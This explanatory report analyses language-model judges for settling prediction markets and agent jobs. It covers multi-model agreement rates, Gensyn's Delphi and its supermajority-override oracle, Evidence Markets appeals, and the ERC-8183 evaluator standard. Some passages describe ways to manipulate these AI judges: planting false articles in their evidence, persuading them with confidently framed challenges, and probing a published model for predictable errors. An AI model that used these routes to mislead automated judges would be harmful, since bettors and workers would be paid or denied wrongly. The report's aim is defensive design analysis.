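GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kota's three models were small or already old when the study appeared. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, including court cases, wars and economic data. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also answered.

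An expert then answered a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. One question had been wrongly answered yes and another wrongly answered no. The other two should have been cancelled because the source named in the rules hadn't published the data. The Gemini agents never cancelled a question on their own. They tended to rely on the short summaries on a search page without checking whether the rules allowed that source, which would be a serious fault in a judge that is supposed to use only sources fixed in advance.

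An error rate of about 4% is far lower than Kota's 17%, but some of the improvement must come from the questions. Other agents wrote about 14,000 questions and kept only the roughly 11% that seemed clear and easy to settle. Nobody was trying to fool the judges either. Still, a platform could screen its markets the same way, and models have improved since.

The sample is also too small for Hall's traders to price the errors precisely. Bosse and colleagues put the true error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a "Yes" share in an event that has certainly happened is worth about 98 cents at the lowest error rate and 90 cents at the highest. Checking a few hundred more cases would narrow this range considerably.

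### Sending doubtful cases to people

Kota's most useful result is that the models' answers were much more reliable when all three agreed. Unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time, but when the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time, not much better than chance. Unanimous answers with an average stated confidence above 0.91 were 97.87% accurate, and the other unanimous answers were 75.42% accurate. Among split votes, confidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

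A platform could therefore pay out automatically when the models agree with high confidence and send everything else to people. In Kota's data, this would settle 563 questions, or 47%, with 12 errors. People would have to decide the other 626, which would take about 136 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed. The 0.91 cutoff was the median in the same data, so a platform should check it on new questions before relying on it.

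Even the confident answers may merit human review when a lot of money is at stake. At $60 an hour, 13 minutes of an expert's time costs $13. With a 2.1% error rate, and assuming the expert catches every error, a review saves money on average once a mistake would misdirect more than about $610. For a $10,000 payment, the expected loss without review is $213, so it makes sense to have a person check every verdict on large contracts. Automatic payment makes more sense for small claims, where a review could cost more than it saves.

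Checking whether the models agree is also a poor way to detect fraud if they all read the same evidence. An article planted in Kota's shared packet could lead all three models to the same wrong verdict with high confidence. If it misled only two, the disagreement would send the case to a person. Kota acknowledges that the study didn't test such attacks. Giving each model a separate search would make the attacks harder but leave people with more disagreements to resolve.

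### Markets that already work this way

Some markets used several models before Hall wrote his article. The trading firm Wintermute (2024) announced a market on that year's US presidential election with an oracle from Chaos Labs. Chaos Labs' *Edge AI Alpha Release* describes a council of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, which had to reach 95% confidence before the result became final. The system repeated the process until the council reached that threshold. An election with a clear winner hardly tests this rule, which is risky for close questions because each rerun is another chance to be confidently wrong and no person ever reviews the case.

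Delphi, the platform that Gensyn launched in April 2026, is the closest match to Hall's proposal. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the creator of a market picks a model from a list and writes the settlement prompt, starting from a template for the subject. The list includes commercial models, which are fast, and open models, which take a little longer but can be rerun by anyone to check the verdict. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told The Block that the model's weights are fixed before the market opens. For a commercial model, keeping the weights fixed depends on the company that runs it. Gensyn can't rewrite a market after launch, so any plan for what happens if the model is withdrawn has to be in the contract from the start.

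The creator of a market on Delphi earns 1.5% of all trading if the market settles successfully, and also provides its first money and keeps a position in it. The person who writes the model's instructions therefore has a stake in the outcome, even if the model has none. Hall's safeguard is that other traders can read the prompt before they bet, but a slant in the wording may be hard to spot until an unexpected case comes up. In Gensyn's tests, vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. With an open model, a trader can rerun the judge and trace the mistake to the prompt, but a rerun that works properly will return the same wrong verdict.

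## Gensyn's design: a model rules first and a supermajority can overturn it

In July 2026, Gensyn proposed an oracle that lets token holders vote to overturn a language model's ruling, an option missing from its description of Delphi. The model, which has fixed weights and a fixed prompt, rules first. Anyone can then take the case to the token holders, who need a supermajority to replace the ruling. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the proposal sets the threshold at 95% of the votes.

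### Two ways to get a wrong answer paid

Suppose a market takes bets on whether it rained on Tuesday, and it did rain. An attacker has bet on "No" and holds some of the votes. Gensyn assumes that all other voters are honest, so they vote to uphold a correct ruling and to replace a wrong one.

If the model correctly answers "Yes", the attacker needs a share of the votes equal to the threshold, a, to overturn the ruling. If the model wrongly answers "No", the attacker only has to keep the honest voters below the threshold, which takes any share over 1 − a. With a threshold of 95%, the attacker needs 95% of the votes to overturn a correct ruling, but just over 5% to protect a wrong one.

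The fewer votes an attack needs, the easier it is. Overturning needs a, so Gensyn scores its ease as 1 − a. Protecting an error needs 1 − a, so its ease is a. Each score is then multiplied by the chance that the attacker gets the opportunity. If e is the model's error rate, the vulnerability is the larger of

(1 − e)(1 − a) and e × a.

Raising the threshold lowers the first term and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

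(1 − e)(1 − a) = e × a

1 − e − a + ea = ea

a = 1 − e.

At that threshold both terms equal e(1 − e). With an error rate of 5%, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. The table shows other thresholds for the same model.

| Threshold | Overturning a correct ruling | Protecting a wrong ruling | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 28.5% |
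| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

These percentages are scores for comparing designs, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Under the rule in the last row, a single dissenting token can keep a wrong ruling in place, yet that rule scores only a quarter of a point worse than the best threshold. With an accurate model, nearly all the improvement in the score comes from making the first ruling hard to change, and very little comes from the appeal.

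The designer also has to know the error rate, e. The best model in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* disagreed with the official result in about 10% of disputed markets. If that were the error rate, the threshold would fall to 90% and the vulnerability would rise to 9%.

### Why a ruling that responds to bets scores one half

At UMA, the first answer comes from a proposer who can see the bets and may have placed some, so the error rate e depends on who proposes. If the proposer is always right, e is 0 and the vulnerability is 1 − a. If an attacker makes the proposal, e can be 100% and the vulnerability is a. A designer who can't rule out either case has to plan for the larger of a and 1 − a, which is smallest at a threshold of 50%, where both are one half.

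A 95% threshold would be dangerous in UMA because a bettor could propose a false answer and protect it with just over 5% of the votes. Gensyn concludes that a simple majority is the best threshold UMA can use, and that a higher one is safe only when bettors can't influence the first ruling.

The proof is correct, but it compares UMA's worst case with a model's ordinary error rate. UMA's figure of one half describes a market where an attacker controls the proposal, rather than a typical market. A coin flip ignores the bets and is wrong half the time, so its vulnerability at the best threshold is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. By this measure, a coin flip is less vulnerable than UMA's proposers, even though about 98% of their answers go undisputed.

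UMA also no longer uses the rule in Gensyn's formula. It raised its threshold from a simple majority to the current 65% in April 2025, shortly after the vote on the Ukrainian minerals deal. This threshold applies to every answer, including the original proposal.

Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a UMA vote in which neither side reached the threshold, possibly because UMA counts all staked tokens and not only votes cast. In that vote, held in one of two disputes over the same market, "Yes" received 65.2% and "too early" received 34.8%. Fewer than 6% of voters had backed "too early", but they included some of the largest holders. They could only delay the result at UMA, but under Gensyn's rule a minority that size could make a wrong first ruling final by blocking the supermajority needed to overturn it.

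### What "credible neutrality" means

Gensyn calls a first ruling credibly neutral if it depends only on what happened and on the state of the world, not on who has bet or how much. Changing the bets while the facts and evidence stay the same must not change the probability of any answer. A human proposer with money in the market doesn't meet this condition, but a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt nearly does, as long as its prompt and sources don't include the market's prices.

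A neutral judge can still rule incorrectly. Gensyn gives the example of a potato, which nobody can bribe but which can't answer a question about rain. The design therefore needs a model that is accurate as well as neutral.

Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality*, had used the term more broadly, for any mechanism whose design lets people easily see that it doesn't favor or disfavor anyone in particular. Such a mechanism should name no specific people or outcomes, run in a way the public can check, stay simple and rarely change. Fixing a model before trading meets the requirement of rarely changing for a given market. Simplicity is a much bigger problem, since language models have billions of parameters and Buterin warns that even fifty interacting parameters leave room to hide rules that favor particular people.

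The public can only partly check the model's rulings. The software for rerunning Delphi's open models, Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, includes proprietary components that users download from the company. The current release may not reproduce some records from older versions, so anyone running a market that stays open for a year should preserve the software along with the model.

### Attackers with 25% and 60% of the votes

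This report adds the following comparison to Gensyn's analysis. It keeps the 5% error rate and the assumption that all voters other than the attacker are honest. In this comparison, the attacker always wants the wrong answer.

| Attacker's share of votes | 50% threshold | 70% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Achieves nothing | Achieves nothing | Keeps every model error in place |
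| 60% | Forces any outcome | Keeps every model error in place | Keeps every model error in place |

An attacker with 60% of the votes can overturn every correct ruling and protect every wrong one if the threshold is 50%. If the threshold is 95%, the attacker can't overturn any ruling and wins only when the model is wrong. Across 1,000 markets, the higher threshold reduces the number of wrong payments from 1,000 to 50.

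An attacker with 25%, by contrast, gains from the higher threshold. The honest voters hold 75%, which at a 50% threshold is enough to uphold every correct ruling and correct every error. At 95% they cannot correct any errors, so the attacker goes from no wrong payments to 50. The design therefore helps against attackers who hold a majority but hurts against smaller ones.

Which effect matters more depends on the share of votes a platform expects attackers to hold. If each market has one attacker, with either 25% or 60% of the votes, the 95% threshold leads to fewer wrong payments than a simple majority when more than 5% of attackers hold 60%. That proportion is plausible for a system like UMA, where ten wallets often control more than half of the votes, if large holders would work together.

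A 70% threshold does even better in this comparison, because it stops the 60% attacker from overturning correct rulings and still lets the honest voters correct errors when the attacker has 25%. Gensyn's formula rates 70% six times worse than 95% because the formula also accounts for attackers with between 70% and 95% of the votes, however rare they might be. A platform that knows its largest holders could choose a threshold based on their share of the votes.

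Keeping a wrong ruling from being overturned is also cheap. At the turnout and token price used earlier to estimate the cost of a majority at UMA, 5% of the votes would cost roughly $510,000, compared with $5.1 million for half.

Gensyn cites the minerals vote as one example of the problem, although the large holder could not have won it without many other voters. A model would probably have answered "No", since no deal had been finished, and overturning that answer would have taken 95% of the votes. In this case the high threshold would have protected the right answer from a mistaken majority as well as from the large holder.

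When the model is wrong, the same threshold means that overturning it takes near-unanimity among people who may honestly disagree. If 6% of honest voters misread the question, the error stands even without an attacker. Such majorities do occur. UMA's voters reached 98.6% in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, but they did not come that close to agreement in the split vote over "too early".

Paying voters for siding with the majority, as UMA and Kleros do, could make corrections even rarer. A voter who knows that the model is wrong but expects only 80% of the others to reject its answer, too few to overturn it, would earn more by upholding it. Gensyn doesn't specify how it would pay voters, and the calculation assumes that they vote truthfully.

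### When bettors can change the evidence

Gensyn's formal definition of neutrality lets the ruling depend on the state of the world, which includes the websites and instruments that the model reads, and a bettor can change those. In the Myrnohrad market, a ruling based on the edited map would have met that definition even if a bettor had made the edit.

Gensyn acknowledges the danger. It lists resistance to data tampering as a separate requirement and leaves the full treatment to a later article. But the 95% threshold makes tampering more attractive, because a forger who controls a little over 5% of the votes can stop honest voters from correcting a ruling based on a forged page, whereas under a simple majority the forger would need at least half.

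Using more sources would make forgery harder, though the sources may not be independent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, warns of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and then use it to settle the bets. A trader who moves the bitcoin price just before a market settles poses a different problem. The price really did cross the threshold, so the model's answer is correct under the rules and honest voters have no reason to overturn it.

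### When the errors are predictable

A model with an average error rate of 5% can be wrong much more often on some kinds of questions. If it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 markets, and 25 of them fall in a group of 50 markets that share a recognizable feature, such as very little news coverage, its error rate in that group is 50%. With the threshold fixed at 95%, Gensyn's formula gives a vulnerability of 47.5% for those markets, compared with 25% under a simple majority.

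Attackers could find such groups by running the published model and prompt on old questions. Without manipulating anything, they could then bet on the answer they expect the model to give and hold enough votes to stop a supermajority from overturning it. One candidate is questions whose sources contain no evidence either way, because of the tendency to answer "No" described in the previous section.

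Gensyn addresses part of this by distinguishing attackers who already hold a bet and discover that the model's mistake pays it off from those who must choose a wrong answer in advance. In a market with six possible answers, a 5% error rate spread evenly over the five wrong ones gives each a 1% chance. For an attacker who must choose in advance, a modified formula then gives a best threshold of about 99% and a vulnerability of just under 1%.

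This doesn't help in a yes-or-no market, which has only one wrong answer. Gensyn also concedes that language models' mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Models may be less reliable in some subjects, languages or periods, and they tend to favor the more confident-sounding framing. Gensyn suggests auditing each model on settled questions, paying people to find biases and perhaps running separate markets on the oracle's decisions. An audit would help a platform avoid subjects where the model is weak, but publishing the results would also show attackers which markets to bet on.

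The proposal also includes an option to base the threshold on the model's confidence in each answer. If the model estimates a 1% chance that its answer is wrong, overturning it takes 99% of the votes, and if it estimates a 40% chance, overturning takes 60%. This works only if the model is wrong about as often as it predicts and bettors can't influence its confidence. Someone who plants a convincing false article may get a wrong answer with 99% confidence, and would then need only slightly more than 1% of the votes to keep it from being overturned.

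Some questions have no agreed right answer, so an error rate can't be measured on them. Gensyn cites the dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit and asks whose judgment should define the truth in such cases. For ambiguity in general, it recommends clearer contract wording.

### What Gensyn runs now

Gensyn doesn't appear to have put the two-layer oracle into use. The news and research list on Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, runs to October 2026 and shows no launch, and its developer documentation has no tool for the oracle.

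In Delphi's test version, "AI-settled" markets still depended on their creators to carry out the settlement. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator ran the chosen model, pasted its output into a form and selected the matching outcome. For models whose results others could verify, the creator also had to collect the evidence, because those models had no internet access.

Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes a market on whether oil will exceed $120 by 14 April. The market's creator looks up the price and enters $107, and the model outputs "No". Anyone can rerun the calculation and confirm that "No" follows from $107, but the check would still pass if the creator had entered the wrong price. A creator with a position in the market could have a motive to do so.

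The creator had 24 hours to settle the market. After that, everyone else got a refund and the creator lost the deposit used to start it. That penalty may be too small. With a $500 deposit and $20,000 of trading, a creator who missed the deadline would lose $800, made up of the deposit and a $300 fee. A creator who had placed a losing bet of more than $800 from another account would therefore have been better off letting the deadline pass and getting that bet refunded.

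Gensyn has since archived the test version's documentation. On the live platform, some partner markets can use outside companies to settle them, which reduces the creator's role. A supermajority vote could help protect against a creator who enters a false price, but with a 95% threshold, the creator could block a correction with just over 5% of the votes.

### Appealing to the same model in *Evidence Markets*

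*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from Gensyn and Harvard, proposes an appeal without a vote. Traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence can determine the result when no outside event will settle the question.

The main example is a market where traders bet on which of several language models is best at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and each question counts in favor of the models that answer it correctly. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it draws the winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more questions correctly. Anyone who can get a bad question accepted can therefore shift the odds toward the model they bet on.

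A language-model judge accepts or rejects each submission, and should reject anything irrelevant, wrong or repeated. For a limited time afterwards, traders can bid a stake for the right to challenge the decision. The bidding is a second-price auction, so the highest bidder wins but the second-highest bid normally sets the price. The winner must write a counter-argument. The judge then rules again after reading the original evidence, its first decision and reasons, and the counter-argument. If it changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

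Hossain and colleagues considered having other traders check the evidence, but those traders would have a reason to approve only what supported their bets. The same objection applies to the token holders in Gensyn's two-layer design, whom the calculation assumes to be honest. Without a vote, a holder with 25% of the tokens has no special power to block a correction, but only the judge model that made the mistake can correct it.

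A second ruling is useful when the first error was partly due to chance. Suppose the judge makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 20 by chance and 30 because of something it learned in training, such as a false fact. If someone challenges all 50 with counter-arguments that add nothing new, and a chance error has a 5% probability of recurring, the second ruling corrects about 19 of the 20 chance errors and repeats the 30 learned in training. This removes more than a third of the errors, but about 30 of the remaining 31 are systematic, so an attacker can predict them.

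A good counter-argument may correct some of the 30, especially if it contains a document or calculation the judge lacked. But if the judge misunderstands the subject, it may reject the correction for the same reason it made the mistake. Seeing its earlier reasons could also make it more likely to repeat them. And if models favor confident framing, as Gensyn says, a well-written challenge could reverse a correct decision. The study proves results about the incentives to report evidence and beliefs, but it doesn't test how often the judge corrects itself.

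Hossain and colleagues expect traders to challenge when they have information that the judge was wrong. But a trader also needs a reasonable chance of winning. With a $50 stake, a $10 reward and a 10% chance of success, a trader loses $44 on average by challenging. The challenge is worthwhile only if a reversal would also raise the value of the trader's bets by more than $440. Traders are therefore least likely to challenge the errors that the judge is least likely to correct.

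The platform earns money from failed challenges, which Hossain and colleagues suggest using to help pay for running the judge. This income gives the platform a reason not to choose a judge that readily corrects its mistakes. Using a different model for the appeal would at least reduce the chance that both rulings share an error. Gensyn's essay mentions a similar idea, in which a party can pay to escalate from a cheap model to a more expensive one, with a token vote as the last resort.

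Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure and that the system would need substantial work before it could handle real money and hostile traders. The auction is one thing that needs fixing, because a trader who benefits from a wrong decision could outbid the honest challengers and then submit a deliberately weak argument. If the best honest bid is $200 and the wrong decision is worth $10,000 to that trader, they could outbid it, lose the stake and still come out far ahead. Hossain and colleagues want upper and lower limits on stakes so that rich traders can't dominate, but a low upper limit would also make this sabotage cheaper.

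## ERC-8183: one evaluator and no appeal

In *Evidence Markets*, a trader who thinks the judge was wrong can pay for a second ruling. ERC-8183, a draft standard for jobs between software agents, has no such appeal. An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) proposes common rules for smart contracts so that programs written by different teams can work together. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is dated 25 February. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* describes it as a joint proposal from the Ethereum Foundation's AI team and Virtuals Protocol, whose marketplace already let agents hire one another.

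### A five-dollar job

Suppose one agent (the client) hires another (the provider) to collect 500 restaurant addresses for $5. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the blockchain address of the evaluator. The evaluator stays the same for the whole job. Once the two sides agree on a price, the client pays $5 into the contract. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash (a short code computed from the file). The file is sent outside the blockchain.

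| State | Who may act | Where the $5 is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client and provider set the price; client pays or cancels | With the client |
| Funded | Provider submits; evaluator may reject; anyone may trigger a refund after the deadline | In the contract |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves or rejects; anyone may trigger a refund after the deadline | In the contract |
| Completed | Nobody | With the provider, minus fees |
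| Rejected | Nobody | Back with the client |
| Expired | Nobody | Back with the client |

Once clients have paid, they can't withdraw the money by themselves, which protects a provider who has started work. The last three states are final. Crapis and colleagues list "no dispute resolution or arbitration" among their security notes and warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily.

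ERC-8183 also comes with reference code, a working example for developers to copy. Under the written rules, the client states the expected price when paying, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The reference code omits this check, so a provider could raise the price from $5 to $50 just before the client pays, and the client would be charged $50 if they had authorized the contract to withdraw that much. The contract's administrator can also change the fees while a job is under way.

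An evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline, as long as nobody has triggered the refund. A client who is owed the $5 should therefore claim it promptly.

### Who the evaluator can be

The client can act as the evaluator, which avoids paying a third party. Otherwise, the client can name a person, a company, a language-model service or another smart contract as evaluator.

ThoughtProof, a company that sells checks of AI output, built an evaluator that sends the work to several language models. In one test described in the *ERC-8183* thread on the developer forum Ethereum Magicians, two of three models approved the work. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the threshold of 0.7, so the service rejected the job. ThoughtProof uses thresholds from 0.5 for a chatbot's answer to 0.9 where lives are at stake, and concedes that it hasn't calibrated them. If the score is the share of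 models that approve, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect with three models, since both require all three to approve.

A contract is a better evaluator when software can check the work exactly, which it can't do for the quality of a research summary. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, a survey with experiments, using tasks whose correct answer was a document's hash. They built cases in which the evaluator misbehaved or stayed silent. With an ordinary evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only eight of 16 correct ones. When they replaced the evaluator with a contract that checked the hash, the escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the wrong ones. The provider could trigger the check, but had to do so before the deadline.

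### Who gains from a false verdict

A client who is also the evaluator can take the 500 addresses, reject the work and get the $5 back, and the contract imposes no penalty. A provider with costs of $4 earns $1 from an honest client and loses $4 to a cheat, so the work stops being worthwhile once one client in five cheats. If the evaluator were a separate party, the provider could send the file only to the evaluator and release it to the client after payment.

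In the opposite fraud, the provider secretly controls the evaluator. The provider submits an empty file, approves it from a second address and collects the money. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that the record would look like that of any successful job. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of collusion alongside bribery, the creation of many fake evaluators and the last-minute substitution of a corrupt one.

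An independent evaluator also has a reason to lean toward approval. The reference code pays the evaluator's fee only on approval and refunds the full price after a rejection. Suppose the fee is 25 cents, or 5% of the price, and checking the file costs the evaluator 3 cents. An evaluator who checks the work earns 22 cents if it is good and they approve it, but loses 3 cents if it is bad and they reject it. An evaluator who approves everything without reading it earns 25 cents every time.

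If the evaluator does nothing, the client gets the refund at the deadline. A dishonest client could therefore pay the evaluator 30 cents to stay silent. That would more than cover the evaluator's lost fee, and the client would still save $4.70. Silence is easier to excuse than a false rejection, because real evaluators sometimes go offline. In tests in spring 2026, ThoughtProof reached a verdict but couldn't submit it because it had not set up its wallet properly. Another evaluator's program stopped checking for jobs after a server error.

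The reference code accepts any deadline more than five minutes away. Two later test jobs expired because a script had given them only two hours, too short for evaluators who worked by hand. The developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, suggested in the thread that wallets refuse to fund jobs with less than a day left.

### When a model gives no usable answer

A language-model evaluator can fail to return a verdict without anyone intending it. Sun and colleagues had 14 models score 120 existing answers to user requests, and added two committees that combined some of the models' votes. Human raters had judged 48 of the answers good enough and 72 not. Each verdict then controlled a payment in an unmodified ERC-8183 contract.

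Of the 1,920 resulting settlements, 952 were payments, 736 were rejections and 232 (12%) were refunds because the evaluator had not produced a usable verdict by the deadline. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict for 39 of the 120 answers, so a provider would not have been paid for them. In 38 of those cases, the model used up its limit of 1,024 tokens before reaching one.

Sun and colleagues then wrote software that could extract a score from badly formatted output. This turned 91 of the expired jobs into 67 payments and 24 rejections. But the human raters had found only 27 of the 67 newly paid answers good enough, so most of the new payments were wrong.

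The models also differed in whether their mistakes mostly hurt the client or the provider. Qwen3.5 2B approved 57 of the 72 poor answers but withheld payment for only four of the 48 good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus, a much stronger model from the same family, approved 16 poor answers and withheld payment for 25 good ones. A client who picks the evaluator would therefore prefer Qwen3.6 Plus, while a provider would prefer Qwen3.5 2B. The human ratings measured general helpfulness, so these aren't error rates for real contracts. A provider should still find out which model will judge the work before accepting a job.

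### Why the authors kept it small

Crapis and colleagues argue that many jobs need only a locked payment, a submission and one party to confirm that the work is done. A small core is easier to implement, and developers can add what they need through hooks, which are optional contracts that run before and after most steps. A hook might reject providers with a poor record.

Several developers in the *ERC-8183* thread thought the core was still too rigid. One compared it with Alkahest, another escrow system, and asked why a rejected provider couldn't make a small correction, or why the client couldn't offer the same escrow to someone else. The authors replied that revisions belong before submission, when a provider commits to "this is my best work", and that hiring someone else is a new job. This rule stops a provider from resubmitting until a judge approves. But because the contract can't pay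 part of the price, a provider rejected over a missing spreadsheet column loses the whole payment.

Hooks add another risk because the client chooses the hook, and a faulty or malicious one can block every step except the refund. If the hook blocks an honest evaluator from approving the 500 addresses, the client can get the $5 back at the deadline. The reference code limits this risk by accepting only hooks that its administrator has approved.

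Developers can add an appeal without changing the standard, because the evaluator may be a contract that waits before it rules. BNB Chain, a blockchain with its own version of the standard, uses such a contract to reverse the default, so the provider gets paid if the client doesn't object within a dispute window. If the client objects, approved voters can reject the work. A BNB Chain announcement describes using UMA's oracle for contested jobs, but the chain's documentation describes a "UMA-style" system with its own list of voters. Developers could also send disputes to a jury of language models, as the GenLayer project does.

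### Deposits and random selection

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking. Sun and colleagues work out how large an evaluator's deposit must be. Let g be the gain from a false approval, t the number of evaluators who must approve, and q the chance that each false vote costs its evaluator the deposit b. Buying the votes doesn't pay if

b > g / (t × q).

With one evaluator and a 10% chance of punishment, a $5 job needs a deposit of more than $50, and a $10,000 job needs more than $100,000. If nobody can prove that a verdict was false, the chance of punishment is zero and no deposit is large enough. Sun and colleagues add that punishing false approvals but not false rejections could make evaluators reject work too often.

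A forum member called Bakugo32 built a test version, the Agent Settlement Protocol, that draws an evaluator at random from those who have put down deposits. This prevents the client from choosing itself, and a provider with a second address can evaluate its own work only if that address is drawn. In two trials of the draw in April 2026, however, the pool had only two members, and one was the provider, so the other was certain to be drawn.

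Bakugo32 also proposed charging the fee on both approvals and rejections, so that evaluators would have no incentive to approve everything. On a $5 job, a fee of 0.5% would give the evaluator 2 cents and a common treasury half a cent. The network charge for submitting a verdict was between 1 and 5 cents, so an evaluator could lose money on every job whatever the verdict. In May the project switched to a fixed fee per evaluation, which covers costs better but means a client now pays for the evaluation even when the work is worthless.

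### Reputation in place of an appeal

A bad reputation doesn't return anyone's $5, but the fear of one might keep an evaluator honest. The strength of that fear depends on how much the evaluator expects to earn from future work. An evaluator who expects 100 more jobs at a profit of 22 cents each has $22 to lose. That makes cheating on a $5 job unattractive, but a provider who delivered worthless work on a $10,000 job could win the evaluator over with a $50 bribe. Reputation is therefore the weakest safeguard for the most valuable jobs, unless the evaluator has a large business to protect. A good record also increases the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how ERC-8183 ties an agent's ability to attract work to the amount of money clients entrust to it.

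ERC-8183 recommends a companion standard, ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three registries, which hold agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of work. Under the recommended scoring, a completed job counts in the provider's favor and a rejected one may count against it. An honest provider whose work was wrongly rejected would lose the payment and could also get a worse record, while a dishonest provider whose work was wrongly approved would get both the money and a better record. If a job expires, the suggested blame falls on the client or the provider, and none falls on an evaluator who gave no verdict.

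There is little feedback so far. Sun and colleagues found 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, and a single issuer had written 645 of them. Of the 219 underlying documents they could read, none contained a job number in the fields they searched, and only two had a structured reference to a payment. A reader usually can't tell whether the reviewer ever hired the agent. The developer of RNWY, a trust-scoring service, wrote in the thread that such reviews are "essentially free to manufacture", and that a rival can use fake ones to lower an honest agent's score. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research showing that many of the registered agents are placeholders.

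Another proposal, ERC-8210, would let a wronged client claim compensation from collateral the responsible party had locked up beforehand. This would help the client more than a bad review would, but someone would again have to decide whether the claim was true.

### Job #3

The best-documented rulings come from play-money tests of Bakugo32's system. One evaluator was Agent Health Monitor (AHM), a program that scores the worker's blockchain wallet on solvency and past behavior but does not evaluate the work itself.

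In April 2026, AHM rejected job #7, a report on processing 4,200 data records, after giving the provider's wallet 58 points out of 100, a grade of D. Bakugo32 explained that the wallet was newly generated for the test and had no history. An evaluator who read the report might well have approved it, and neither the client nor the provider could have known which method the evaluator would use. The next version of the system let evaluators declare their methods in advance.

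ThoughtProof was the provider for job #3 on a later version of the contracts, which had restarted the numbering. AHM again gave 58 points and a D, but this time it also marked its confidence as "INSUFFICIENT" and approved the work. AHM's operator, Pablo, argued that rejecting someone on a score with insufficient confidence would be indefensible. The same objection applies to paying someone on that score. Two wallets with the same grade and no history got opposite results, and the evaluator hadn't assessed the work in either case.

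ThoughtProof later reviewed AHM's reasoning and found the approval justified, but the decision had gone in ThoughtProof's own favor. ThoughtProof checked whether AHM had treated its missing data consistently, not whether the client got what it paid for.

### Should an evaluator be able to abstain?

Bakugo32 asked whether the standard needed a third option for an evaluator who can't assess a job. Pablo argued against it in the same discussion, saying that an approval with a low-confidence flag gives people more information than an abstention. The flag may help someone studying the evaluator later, but the contract doesn't read it, and the provider has already been paid by the time the client does.

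He also thought that letting evaluators abstain easily would remove the pressure on them to improve. This is a fair worry, particularly if abstaining carried no penalty. He said that a job AHM can't assess might suit an evaluator with a different method. That is a reason to reassign such jobs, but he feared that they would then circulate forever as each evaluator abstained in turn. A limit on the number of attempts would prevent this, and Bakugo32's system already had one for its random draw.

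Pablo's own solution was to have the evaluator's software hold doubtful cases instead of ruling on them. But ERC-8183 can't hold a payment past its deadline, so unless another judge rules in time, a held case ends in a refund and the client wins.

Bakugo32 accepted Pablo's arguments and closed the question, and later posts in the thread kept the two verdicts. ThoughtProof has since proposed letting either its reasoning check or AHM's wallet check veto a payment. If each check wrongly vetoes 5% of good jobs, and their errors are independent, together they would block almost 10% of good jobs.

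The lack of an option to abstain mattered again in May, when AHM couldn't retrieve the file for a different job, also numbered 3, on another new version of the contracts. It rejected the job, and the two sides ran it again as job #5. Abstaining would have required a rule for who gets the money, and a refund might have been sensible. But abstaining would have kept a technical fault from looking like bad work in the provider's record.

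### How much people use it

Most of the reported activity comes from Agent Commerce Protocol, the marketplace that Virtuals ran before the standard. *The Commerce Layer* (Antoine, 2026) puts its volume at more than $3 million across 3,400 agents. A few weeks later, BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported nearly two million completed jobs and over 18,000 agents. The two blog posts probably count agents differently, but dividing the first post's volume by the second's job count gives a rough average price of $1.50 per job. The smallest Kleros jury in the earlier example, at $60, would cost 40 times as much, so leaving out appeals is easier to defend for these jobs than for the $10,000 booking page.

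Virtuals' marketplace didn't test independent evaluators much, either. Mao and colleagues describe a design in which a third-party agent checks the work before payment. But the operator of Sentinel, a service that has scored agents there since February 2026, wrote in the thread that Virtuals itself handled acceptance, checking and payment.

Use of the new standard looks much smaller. CardZero has run a version with real money since April 2026. Its developer reported a full trial of five transactions and advised users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until an outside audit. One of its automatic checks tests whether a file has the agreed structure, so a list of 500 invented addresses would pass. BNB Chain has also launched its version for real payments, and EtherWorld reports that World Chain, a blockchain built around proof that its users are human, has adopted the standard. Bakugo32's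 system was still on a test network in the summer, and its audit had been postponed.

None of these figures measure how often evaluators were wrong. ERC-8183 has no dispute function, so a cheated client or provider leaves no complaint on the blockchain. Sun and colleagues prove that good and bad work can produce the same approval record if the record doesn't include evidence tied to the task. A completed job is one that an evaluator approved, so someone would have to examine the work itself to find out how many of the two million approvals were deserved.

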